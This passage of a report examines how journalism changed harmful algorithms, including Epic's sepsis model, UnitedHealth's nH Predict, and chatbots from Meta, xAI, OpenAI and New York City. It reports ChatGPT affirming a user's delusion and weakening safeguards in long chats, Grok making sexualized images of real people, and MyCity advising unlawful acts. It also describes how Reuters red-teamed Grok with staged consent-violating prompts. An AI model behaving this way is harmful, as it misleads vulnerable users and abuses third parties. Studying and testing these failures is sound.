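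They also disagree about what to do about false alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a while after each one, and found that doing so for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts. At Tufts, a simulated eight-hour silence cut the AUROC to 0.53. A false alarm soon after a patient arrives can suppress a correct alert that would have come later.

Nobody has yet shown that the new version saves lives. None of the three studies set out to measure that.

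Hospitals also have to switch to the better model to benefit from it. In August 2025, three years after the overhaul, Epic reported that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new version, while more than 100 organizations were still on the old one. Switching takes work. Mass General Brigham, for example, trained its copy on about 250,000 earlier visits. In 2026, when the pooled analysis found that Epic's models fell short of its claims, an Epic spokesperson told the reporter Anuja Vaidya that most of the studies concerned first-generation models, and pointed to the four-system test of the new one. That is a fair defense of the new model, but it doesn't help patients in hospitals that still run the old one.

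### A forecast of how long care should last

The other product STAT investigated concerns patients who have left the hospital but can't yet go home, for instance because they need to learn to walk again. Many older Americans get health insurance through Medicare Advantage, a set of plans that private companies run under the federal Medicare program. The insurer decides how many days in a nursing home or rehabilitation center it will pay for.

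UnitedHealth, which sells such plans, bought naviHealth in May 2020 for more than $1 billion. NaviHealth's nH Predict forecasts how many days of care a patient will need. This could help in planning a discharge. The dispute is over what happens when the patient isn't ready to leave on the forecast day.

STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers had set a target for clinical employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. STAT relied on internal documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. On a forecast of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, employees would have had more room to let an individual stay longer, but they would have had to offset longer stays with shorter ones.

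The company says it uses the tool only as a guide. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that answers for naviHealth, said the tool isn't used to make coverage determinations. Sweden's benefits agency made much the same argument about its fraud score. The statement about naviHealth's tool may be literally true if a person signs every refusal. But an employee who is checked on how closely she follows a forecast isn't free to ignore it, so the 1 percent target matters more than who signs.

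The target would also make the forecast hard to test. Suppose nH Predict forecasts 17 days for a woman who needs 25. If the insurer stops paying on day 17 and she can't afford to stay, she leaves, and the records show a 17-day stay that matches the forecast. The sepsis model didn't have this problem, because its score doesn't affect whether a patient develops sepsis. To find the errors in nH Predict, somebody would have to follow patients after they left, or compare them with similar patients whose insurer hadn't used the tool.

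Appeals offer a rougher check, but the figures are easy to misread. Suppose an insurer refuses to extend 1,000 stays, 10 patients appeal, and 9 of them win. The reversal rate is 90 percent, but it covers only the refusals that patients appealed, and we know almost nothing about the other 990. Patients with the strongest cases, or with relatives who can handle the paperwork, are probably the most likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong refusals could be far lower. The insurer can't assume that the 990 were right, either, as Australia's government did when it counted every unchallenged Robodebt as correct. A reversal also doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was wrong, because the reviewer was judging the refusal and may have had medical evidence that the forecast didn't take into account.

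### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

In November 2023, after STAT's reporting, patients and the heirs of patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota, seeking to represent a nationwide class of plan members. They allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in violation of the patients' insurance agreements.

Judge John Tunheim allowed only part of the case to continue. He ruled that federal Medicare law overrode several of the state-law claims, but he let the patients argue that UnitedHealth had broken the terms of its own coverage documents, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The court may therefore decide the case on what the insurer promised about how it would make decisions, without ruling on how often the forecasts were wrong. Eric Loomis's challenge to COMPAS was also mostly about issues other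 than the score's error rates.

Much of the fight since then has been over documents. UnitedHealth asked the court to limit evidence at first to whether it had used nH Predict instead of doctors to decide the named patients' claims, and to require wider evidence only if the patients got past that stage. The court refused in September 2025, finding that the split would cause delay and duplicate work. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) shows that the company was still resisting the patients' requests the following February.

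The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge on March 9, gave the patients most of what they needed to test STAT's account. UnitedHealth must produce all documents since January 2017 that analyze or discuss nH Predict, records on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and documents about government investigations into its use of AI on claims. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* lists these along with performance reviews and pay records for the care coordinators and medical directors. The pay records may be the most important, because they could show whether the company rewarded employees for sticking to the forecast. The patients will also get the names of the staff involved in refusing care to 300 members of the proposed class.

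The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, took the order as a sign that courts may force insurers to reveal how such tools work. In Australia, a public inquiry obtained the files that led to the second Robodebt settlement, whereas the patients' lawyers in the UHC case have to seek files through repeated court motions.

The case is still a long way from a result. In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for arguing whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add to its original list of 23 defenses the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The doctrine matters because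 the patients want damages for a "price premium," claiming that members paid too much for plans that used nH Predict (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). UnitedHealth hasn't conceded any fault in the tool, and the lawsuit has yet to win anyone compensation.

### Who could measure the failure

Hospitals and doctors could find out that Epic's model was failing. The hospitals' own records contained both the scores and the patients' outcomes, so Michigan's researchers could test the model without Epic's formula or a records request. Staff could also see the false alarms on every shift.

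Hospitals also had reasons to act on what they found. American regulators judge them partly on how they handle sepsis, and false alarms take up staff time. Some could stop using the model. In 2026, STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* described doctors who tuned the alerts out and hospitals that switched them off. Epic also had rivals selling sepsis models, and it could not easily reassure customers who had their own figures. These pressures made a fix likely even without press coverage. The coverage probably helped most by telling hospitals that hadn't tested the model what others had found.

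UnitedHealth uses nH Predict, and by the insurer's own measure the tool may be working well. A forecast that is too short saves the company money, at least until a patient appeals. Patients buy the insurance, but not the forecast, and they can't switch it off or compare it with a rival's. Johnson and colleagues found a similar pattern across their 40 cases, where algorithms were dropped faster when the people affected were also the users.

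Patients also have less time than hospitals, which can spend a year collecting data on a bad model. Someone in a nursing home has to decide within days whether to leave, pay the bill herself or appeal. Even those who sue may not live to see the outcome. The *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) asked the court that July to replace William Hull with the executors of his estate, making him the fourth of the eight named plaintiffs to be represented by an estate.

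## Chatbots from Meta, xAI, OpenAI and New York City

Unlike UnitedHealth's forecasting tool, which patients couldn't question, the chatbots in this section are open to anyone with an internet connection. They run on large language models, software that learns from huge amounts of text how to reply to whatever a user types. Reporters can test them without a records request or a leak, and can repeat the same requests after a company announces a fix. Reuters did this in January 2026 with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and still got sexualized images of real people most of the time.

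Output testing also showed that New York City's chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. A leaked document revealed Meta's rules for how its chatbots could talk with children, and saved conversations showed how ChatGPT had reinforced some users' delusions.

### Meta's rules on romantic talk with children

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards." The document, 200-odd pages long, set out which behavior staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual," according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. They also allowed false medical information. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the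 rules.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent questions earlier that month, so the change came before the article was published. The cause is unusually clear because Meta itself said the reporters' questions prompted the removal.

Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the article. In his *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, Senator Edward J. Markey accused the company of leaving the rules unchanged until Reuters made them public. That is slightly unfair about the timing, but Markey had reason to be annoyed, because he had written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the company's chatbots in September 2023, almost two years earlier.

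Deleting a passage from a rulebook doesn't retrain a chatbot built under the old rules. The rulebook also didn't show how often chatbots had flirted with children. It described behavior that staff should tolerate, with the caveat that this wasn't necessarily "ideal or even preferable." Some chatbots may never have flirted with children, and others may have gone further than the rules allowed.

At the end of August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them. In October it promised parents more control over chats with its AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready.

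All of these were Meta's own announcements. An outsider could check them by opening accounts with a teenager's date of birth and trying the forbidden topics. A good test would also need accounts that gave a false adult age, because the limits protect only users Meta recognizes as children.

### The images Grok posted in public

Users reach Grok through X, Musk's social network, or through its own app and website. In December 2025 xAI let everyone generate and edit images with it. Within weeks users were replying to photos of women and children on X and asking Grok to put them in bikinis, remove their clothes or pose them sexually. Grok's account posted the results publicly.

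This made the scale much easier to measure than in most earlier cases. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, analyzed over 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53 percent. Women made up 81 percent of those people, so roughly 43 percent of all the images showed women in minimal attire. The two groups used different samples and definitions, so the close match is partly luck, but it makes a large error in either figure unlikely.

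The figures for children are less certain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to depict children. AI Forensics found people who looked 18 or younger in 2 percent of its images, but it relied on Google's Gemini model to guess their ages.

In early January, xAI limited image generation to paying users. On January 14, it announced that it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The restriction applied to everyone on X, including subscribers. Read literally, though, it covered only the account that answers in public, not the Grok chatbot, where people make images in private.

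Some governments accepted the announcement. The Philippines said on January 21 that it would restore access to Grok because the developer had promised to remove the image tools, according to Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). Malaysia lifted its block too, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, called the changes "a welcome development."

### The retest by nine reporters

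Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) tested the fix. Six men and three women on the Reuters staff in the US and Britain gave the chatbot photos of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked it to show the person in a sexually provocative or humiliating pose. In many prompts they invented a story, for example that the photo showed a shy colleague who hadn't agreed to this and that the sender planned to pass the image around the office as a joke.

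The counts appear in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a reprint of the story:

| Reuters's tests of Grok | January 14–16 | January 27–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualized images produced | 45 | 29 |
| Share | 82% | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 successes, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the images to degrade the person.

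The second batch is the better test of the fix, because the first began on the day of the announcement and xAI's lawyers later said the full safeguards were in place as of January 20. In the second batch, a week after that date, two out of three requests still worked.

A longer version of the story, LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, explains that Reuters couldn't tell whether the rate fell between the batches because of a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness. With so few prompts, a 15-point gap would appear by chance roughly one time in ten if nothing had changed. Of the 24 prompts that failed, only seven brought a message calling the request inappropriate. The others got no response, an error message or a picture of somebody else, so some may not have been refusals.

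The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and got no images from any of them. This comparison was probably the most useful part of the design, because without it xAI could have argued that no company can reliably block such requests.

The reporters limited the test to pictures of colleagues who knew about the experiment, and they didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. They wrote prompts meant to provoke a refusal, so the 67 percent doesn't describe ordinary use of Grok. They also confirmed that part of the fix had worked, since the public account no longer produced the same flood of images. xAI repeatedly answered their questions with "Legacy Media Lies."

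IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (June 2026) reported that a *WIRED* analysis had found sexualized deepfakes of famous women still on the platform. Researchers nonetheless thought that the undressing of real people had declined since January. Like the earlier evidence, this suggests that xAI made a real repair but described it as more complete than it was.

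### Courts and regulators after the retest

A Dutch court was the first in Europe to order an AI image generator to stop making such pictures. Offlimits, a Dutch organization that works against online sexual abuse, sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the decisive evidence. On March 9, the defendants wrote to Offlimits, categorically denying that Grok could still produce this material. The same day, Offlimits uploaded a single photo of a real person, and Grok made a sexualized video from it without any check on consent.

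One video doesn't show how often the safeguards failed, but it is enough to refute the companies' claim that such a video was impossible. The court also noticed that xAI was arguing both that it had made child abuse images impossible and that nobody could give a 100 percent guarantee. On March 26 the court ordered the companies to stop and set a penalty of €100,000 a day for each defendant that failed to comply. It wanted the threat of a penalty to hold the companies to their own stated aims, according to The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines*.

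Regulators have been slower. Ofcom opened an investigation of X on January 12, citing the widespread reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by October 14 it had narrowed the case to illegal content and had yet to issue even a provisional finding. It also found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes see pornography on X, a fault unrelated to the Grok reports, which the company fixed immediately. British law also limits what Ofcom can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Reuters's requests succeeded in the chatbot, so Ofcom had the least power over the part of the problem that xAI had not fixed.

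The European Commission opened its own case against X on January 26 and still hadn't decided it in early December, when an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect. The Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), X had filed three such reports without mentioning Grok as a risk. Vergnolle reasonably doubts that a new ban will help much if the Commission doesn't enforce the older duties.

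Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23 under state consumer protection laws. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that both lawsuits draw heavily on news outlets' investigations. Virginia alleges that X's January statements about its new restrictions were "false, deceptive or misleading," since users could still make sexualized images in the separate app and website. The state wants $2,500 for each willful violation. The company, which has renamed xAI as SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

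No court has ruled on these claims. Under the legal theory behind them, though, a company may break the law a second time if it tells customers it has fixed a product and reporters can show otherwise. This gives a retest more force than it had in most of the earlier cases. HMRC, for example, could apologize to "a small number" of families and revise the statement later with few consequences.

### New York City's business chatbot

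New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in the fall of 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams, to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 The Markup and THE CITY, a local newsroom, reported that it was often wrong in ways that could get people into legal trouble. TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York’s functionally unusable business* summarizes some of the chatbot's answers, including that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, both of which city law forbids. The chatbot also got the minimum wage wrong.

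This evidence was clear and easy to check because anyone could ask the chatbot the same question and compare its answer with the law. Unlike the COMPAS evidence, it raised no argument about base rates, and nobody had to wait for missing data.

*Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (The Markup, 2024) and *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) both reported that the city kept the chatbot online despite its problems. According to The Markup, Adams acknowledged the problems at a press conference and said staff were working on them. The site now warned visitors to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice." Because the chatbot's purpose was to tell people what the law requires, the warning amounted to advice not to use it. Like the Wisconsin court's warnings about COMPAS, it shifted the risk of errors to the reader without making errors less common.

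The chatbot was still there 22 months later. At the end of January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "unusable" and announced that he would end it, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). He presented this as a way to save money at a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap, according to Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The bot cost around half a million dollars, or about one dollar for every $24,000 of the gap, so saving money can't have been the main reason. The reporting had made this small expense a memorable example of the previous administration's waste.

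The investigation probably helped to end the chatbot, but only after someone with no stake in it took office. Adams had launched the tool, so ending it would have meant admitting his own mistake. Nobody can say how many business owners followed its advice in the meantime, which makes redress nearly impossible. A landlord who wrongly turned away a tenant has no reason to report it, and the tenant wouldn't know that a chatbot was involved.

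### ChatGPT users in crisis

The harm that reporters found in ChatGPT in 2025 built up over weeks, whereas a wrong answer about the minimum wage shows up in a single reply. *The New York Times* reported that Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto, spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking with the chatbot. It persuaded him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He repeatedly asked whether this was real, and it kept assuring him that it was. Brooks gave the newspaper his whole transcript, so the reporters could see where the conversation went wrong.

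In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and quoted from his chats with ChatGPT. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and in September it introduced parental controls.

Transcripts like these are excellent evidence of what the chatbot did to one person, but they can't show how many others had a similar experience, because the people who contact a newspaper or a lawyer are those who were seriously harmed and noticed. OpenAI could estimate the number because it has everyone's conversations. It published its estimates on October 27 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), along with its own measurements of an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

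| OpenAI's figures | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Acceptable replies in a hard automated test, before and after | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with the older GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

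The small percentages in the first row represent many people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied them to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, so adding the numbers would count some people more than once. The numbers also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because any product with 800 million users will have some users with psychosis.

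Small detection errors could distort the estimates because the signs are so rare. Suppose 700 out of a million users are in a psychotic or manic crisis, and OpenAI's detector wrongly flags only one in every 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about 1,000 people by mistake, more than the number who are ill. The same effect lowered the precision of the fraud detectors when errors were uncommon. OpenAI makes this point in a footnote and warns that its estimates may change materially.

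The improvements are large on every measure, but each row makes a different comparison. The fall in bad replies in real use compares the update with the August 15 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI also didn't publish the rate of bad replies before or after the change. A 65 percent fall could mean a drop from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 50 percent to 17.5 percent, and the second would leave five times as many bad replies.

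In the automated test, the August model's replies met OpenAI's own standard in only 27 percent of the hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. OpenAI picked those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary use was surely much lower.

More than 170 clinicians helped with tasks that included writing model answers and rating the chatbot's replies. When they rated the same reply, they agreed on whether it was acceptable 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even a careful grader has no firm standard to apply. OpenAI recruited the clinicians, wrote the definitions and chose the conversations, so the company was testing its own fix. That doesn't make the results wrong, and ratings of real replies by outside doctors are better evidence than a press release.

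The day after the announcement, Steven Adler, who had led safety research at OpenAI until late 2024, made a similar complaint in an opinion article in *The New York Times*. He argued that the public shouldn't have to take the company's word for it. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* discusses the article.

OpenAI's announcement mentioned neither the reporting nor the Raine lawsuit. Given the timing, both probably sped up the work, although the company had already been consulting clinicians for months. OpenAI promised to include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide in its standard tests of future models. It also warned that later figures may not be comparable with these, because its measuring tools will change. It has since released newer models, so the October results describe an outdated version of ChatGPT.

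### What outsiders could check again

Whether a reporter would know that one of these faults had returned depends on the evidence that exposed it. Reuters could repeat its Grok test in an afternoon, and anyone could just as quickly ask the New York chatbot about housing vouchers again. Repeating the Meta investigation would take another leak, because the company can rewrite its rules without telling anyone. An outsider can check whether a Meta chatbot flirts with a test account, but only the rulebook or a source inside the company would show whether staff had permitted this or failed to prevent it.

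Conversations like Brooks's are the hardest to repeat. A reporter can type Brooks's first message into the current ChatGPT, but the reply will differ from the one he got, and so will everything that follows. Testers can partly get around this by writing many long conversations and grading the replies, but they don't know whether those conversations resemble what vulnerable people type. If the chatbot still feeds a delusion in, say, 5 percent of staged conversations, they can't tell whether that affects a few hundred people a week or a few hundred thousand.

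## What decided whether reporting worked

The table compares 14 systems that journalists investigated. The owners gave up four for good, suspended two, repaired six and left two as they were. The people harmed received money in only four cases. "First report" means the first investigation to get wide attention, though a few local stories and academic papers came earlier.

| System | Launch to first report | First report to change | Outcome | Who ordered it | Redress | Did it return? |
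|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 8 years in Broward, 4 in Wisconsin | 7 weeks | Repair (warning labels, Wisconsin only) | State supreme court | None | Never stopped |
| Robodebt | 3 months | 2 months for a partial fix, 35 for the stop | Abandonment | Government, on legal advice during a lawsuit | Refunds and two settlements | No |
| Dutch childcare risk model | 5 years | 1 month for a partial fix, longer for the stop | Abandonment | Tax authority | At least €30,000 per recognized parent | No |
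| DUO's student score | 11 years | Weeks at most | Suspension | Education minister | Refunds, plus €500 or €2,000 | Not so far |
| Swedish parents' benefit score | 11 years | 8 months | Suspension | The agency, during a regulator's inquiry | None | Not so far |
| HMRC's travel checks | 2 months | Days | Repair | HMRC | Back payments, £3,200 in compensation | Yes, after 4 months |
| Allegheny's screening tool | Almost 6 years | No change | No change | Nobody | None | Never stopped |
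| Oregon's screening tool | 4 years | 3 weeks | Abandonment | The agency | None | No |
| Epic's sepsis model | 3 years | 13 months | Repair | Epic | None | Some hospitals kept the old version |
| nH Predict | Unknown | No change | No change | Nobody | None so far | Never stopped |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Unknown | Before publication | Repair | Meta | None | Outsiders can't tell |
| Grok's image editing | Weeks | Weeks | Repair (partial) | xAI, then a Dutch court | None so far | Fault never fully fixed |
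| New York's business chatbot | 5 months | Weeks for a warning, 22 months for the stop | Abandonment | A new mayor | None | No |
| ChatGPT in long conversations | Under 3 years | Weeks to months | Repair | OpenAI | None so far | Outsiders can't tell |

Rotterdam's welfare model isn't in the table because the city had paused it two years before reporters published their findings. Spain's electricity discount program is missing because the dispute was over access to its code. The Universal Credit advances model is missing because campaigners, auditors and MPs had at least as much to do with the changes as the press.

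Reporters found some of these systems within months and others only after a decade. Volume explains much of the difference. Robodebt and HMRC's checks each sent out thousands of letters a week, so many people got a letter they knew was wrong at about the same time. DUO spread its accusations over 11 years, and each student could see only one case. The Grok and New York faults came to light quickly because anyone could see or reproduce them.

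A quick first change didn't always fix the main fault. Within about two months, Wisconsin added warning labels, New York added a disclaimer, xAI limited the public Grok account and Australia paused averaging, but each left the main fault in place. HMRC and DUO acted just as quickly and stopped the part that was causing the harm.

### Two surveys of cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Of these, 32 were in policing and justice, and 12 dealt with welfare and benefit fraud. The team recorded every factor that seemed to contribute to each decision, an average of 2.4 per system.

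Critical media investigation was a factor in 24 of the 61 cases. Criticism or protest from civil society was a factor in 26, and officials' own doubts about whether the system worked were a factor in 31. Legal action was a factor in 19, but in nine of those a city council had banned facial recognition or predictive policing, so only about ten involved lawsuits or official complaints. Concerns inside government about privacy, bias or fairness were a factor in 13.

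Agencies choose which reason to give, so the gap between 31 and 13 may not mean that reporters get further by showing that a system doesn't work than by showing that it's unfair. Saying that a system didn't work well enough is less embarrassing than saying that it discriminated, and it invites fewer claims for compensation. Oregon's agency gave its staff one reason and reporters another.

Critical coverage was more common when a system was already running. Agencies cancelled 31 of the 61 after putting them into use, and 17 of those had critical coverage. If the survey counted coverage the same way throughout, only seven of the other 30 did. This makes sense, because reporters can't interview people harmed by a system that nobody has used yet. Eighteen of those 30 were bans that came before any known use, many of them on facial recognition.

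The survey also suggests that reporting can lead to a cancellation by prompting an official review. Critical reviews by official bodies contributed in 12 cases, and almost all of those had critical coverage too. Canada's privacy commissioners, for example, opened an investigation of the facial recognition company Clearview AI after media reports about it, and Clearview then stopped offering the service in Canada. The Swedish regulator's inquiry began in much the same way. The British audit of the travel checks followed articles in *The Guardian* and The Detail, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

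Johnson and colleagues included 16 surviving systems among their 40, so they could ask how the abandoned ones differed. They named seven factors:

- whether the people affected use the product themselves or may not know it exists
- what the owner hopes to gain from it
- how many other processes depend on it
- how early the public hears about it
- how much access outsiders have for testing
- how visible the criticism is
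- whether regulators and lawmakers are willing to act

The clearest examples involve how much depended on the algorithm. Nothing else relied on Tessa, the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, and the association dropped it after users posted its harmful advice. When courts ruled against Arkansas's home-care algorithm, officials had to scramble to build a new process, including training human assessors.

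Most owners who gave up a system did so voluntarily. When a court or regulator used existing law to stop a system, it took much longer, often several years. Johnson and colleagues therefore favor new laws that ban a particular use, which they say take far less time than litigation. But Redden and colleagues found that the council bans in their survey followed years of campaigning, so a ban is quick only if you count from the introduction of the bill. Courts can also act quickly, as with the Dutch order against Grok, which came about three months after the images began to spread.

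Neither survey shows how often reporting succeeds. Redden and colleagues looked only at systems that had ended, so they did not count the ones that reporters investigated and agencies kept. Their results would be the same whether there were 24 of those, meaning reporting preceded a cancellation half the time, or 276, meaning it did so 8 percent of the time. They also found cases partly by searching news stories, which probably makes coverage look more common among cancelled systems than it is.

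The 40 systems have a similar problem, because Johnson and colleagues picked campaigns that had left enough documents to build a timeline. They also sometimes give the press more credit than the evidence supports. For example, they say coverage played a critical role in Oregon, although the agency said it had been considering a change for a long time.

### The companies that researchers named

A better test would compare companies that critics had named with similar companies they hadn't. The closest existing study examined software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph.

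In early 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. They tested the products on photographs of members of parliament, roughly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three products made by far the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

That August, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products and added two, from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. They published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. The gap in the table is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, in percentage points. Darker-skinned women always had the highest error rate.

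| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months, and their gaps shrank by half or more. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, had gaps similar to those the named companies had the year before. Kairos's chief executive had written publicly about the audit, so knowing about the problem apparently wasn't enough to make a company fix it.

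The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have started out worse and improved too. The comparison also covers only five companies, and the researchers didn't assign them at random. They added Amazon because it was promoting its product to police.

Amazon's response to being named makes the result more convincing. The company had done worst when nobody had named it, but *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit, reports that it too released an update after researchers had publicly tested its product.

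The same audit found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps on guessing sex, the task on which researchers had publicly tested them. It suggests that audits may push companies to fix only what has been tested. In a separate study of 189 face-matching algorithms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. xAI also fixed only the part of Grok that people were watching, its public account, and did not fix the private chatbot.

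The companies' own figures were also unreliable. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women after its update, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. IBM had counted only the answers its software was at least 99 percent confident of.

These results are for products from 2017 and 2018, and IBM left the facial recognition market in 2020. They show what naming a company can do in favorable conditions, where anyone can repeat the test and a fix makes the product better. Publicity may not have been necessary in every case. The researchers sent the companies their paper in December 2017, and IBM released a new version 66 days later, about two weeks after the first major news story. It must have started work before that story appeared, much as Meta cut its rules on children when Reuters asked about them.

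### Which causes mattered most

Most of the deployers in the first table had less to gain from a fix than the face-analysis companies did. Five things could explain why some yielded and others didn't: a person with the power to stop the system, the cost of stopping it, the deployer's willingness to accept the facts, identifiable victims, and outcome data. Any ranking is a judgment, because there are only 14 cases and the causes often occur together. But having a person with the power to stop the system seems to matter most, followed by the cost of stopping it.

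Several systems stopped because someone with the power to end them had not helped launch them. Dijkgraaf had inherited DUO's score, and on the day the story appeared he wrote to parliament that he found it a particularly worrying signal, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2023). Mamdani ended a chatbot that his predecessor had kept. Leon, who took the first steps toward stopping Robodebt, had taken over the department from Campbell. In Allegheny County, by contrast, Dalton had helped introduce the tool and was still in charge when reporters questioned it.

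Institutions that had the power to correct a system and no stake in it didn't always do so. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could have barred COMPAS scores from sentencing but required only that they carry warnings. HMRC did have a stake, yet it halted its own checks. No single senior official was in charge of that program, so perhaps nobody senior felt obliged to defend the checks.

The next factor is how much the operator stood to lose by stopping. DUO could replace its score with a random draw and keep paying grants, and Oregon had another screening process ready. But Australia had already counted Robodebt's savings in its budget, and an insurer saves money every day it uses a forecast that shortens nursing-home stays. Switching off New York's chatbot would have cost little money, but it would have embarrassed the mayor who had launched it.

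HMRC again fits less well, because halting the checks was expensive. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC had assumed they would save £128 million in the first year and estimates that the first round of cases saved £60 million. But HMRC knew it could restart the checks, which made halting them easier than abandoning them.

Deployers who accepted the facts often acted quickly, but some may have accepted them because they had already decided to act. Admitting a fault didn't force anyone to act. The Swedish agency didn't dispute the reporters' figures but kept its model for another eight months, and New York's city hall acknowledged its chatbot's mistakes but left it online for almost two years. Disputing the facts helped deployers more than a concession helped their critics. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool both stayed in use in part because officials could cite research in their favor.

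Identifiable victims did surprisingly little to stop a system, though they mattered much more for compensation. Robodebt had thousands of victims within months, many with payslips that proved their case, yet it ran for almost three more years.

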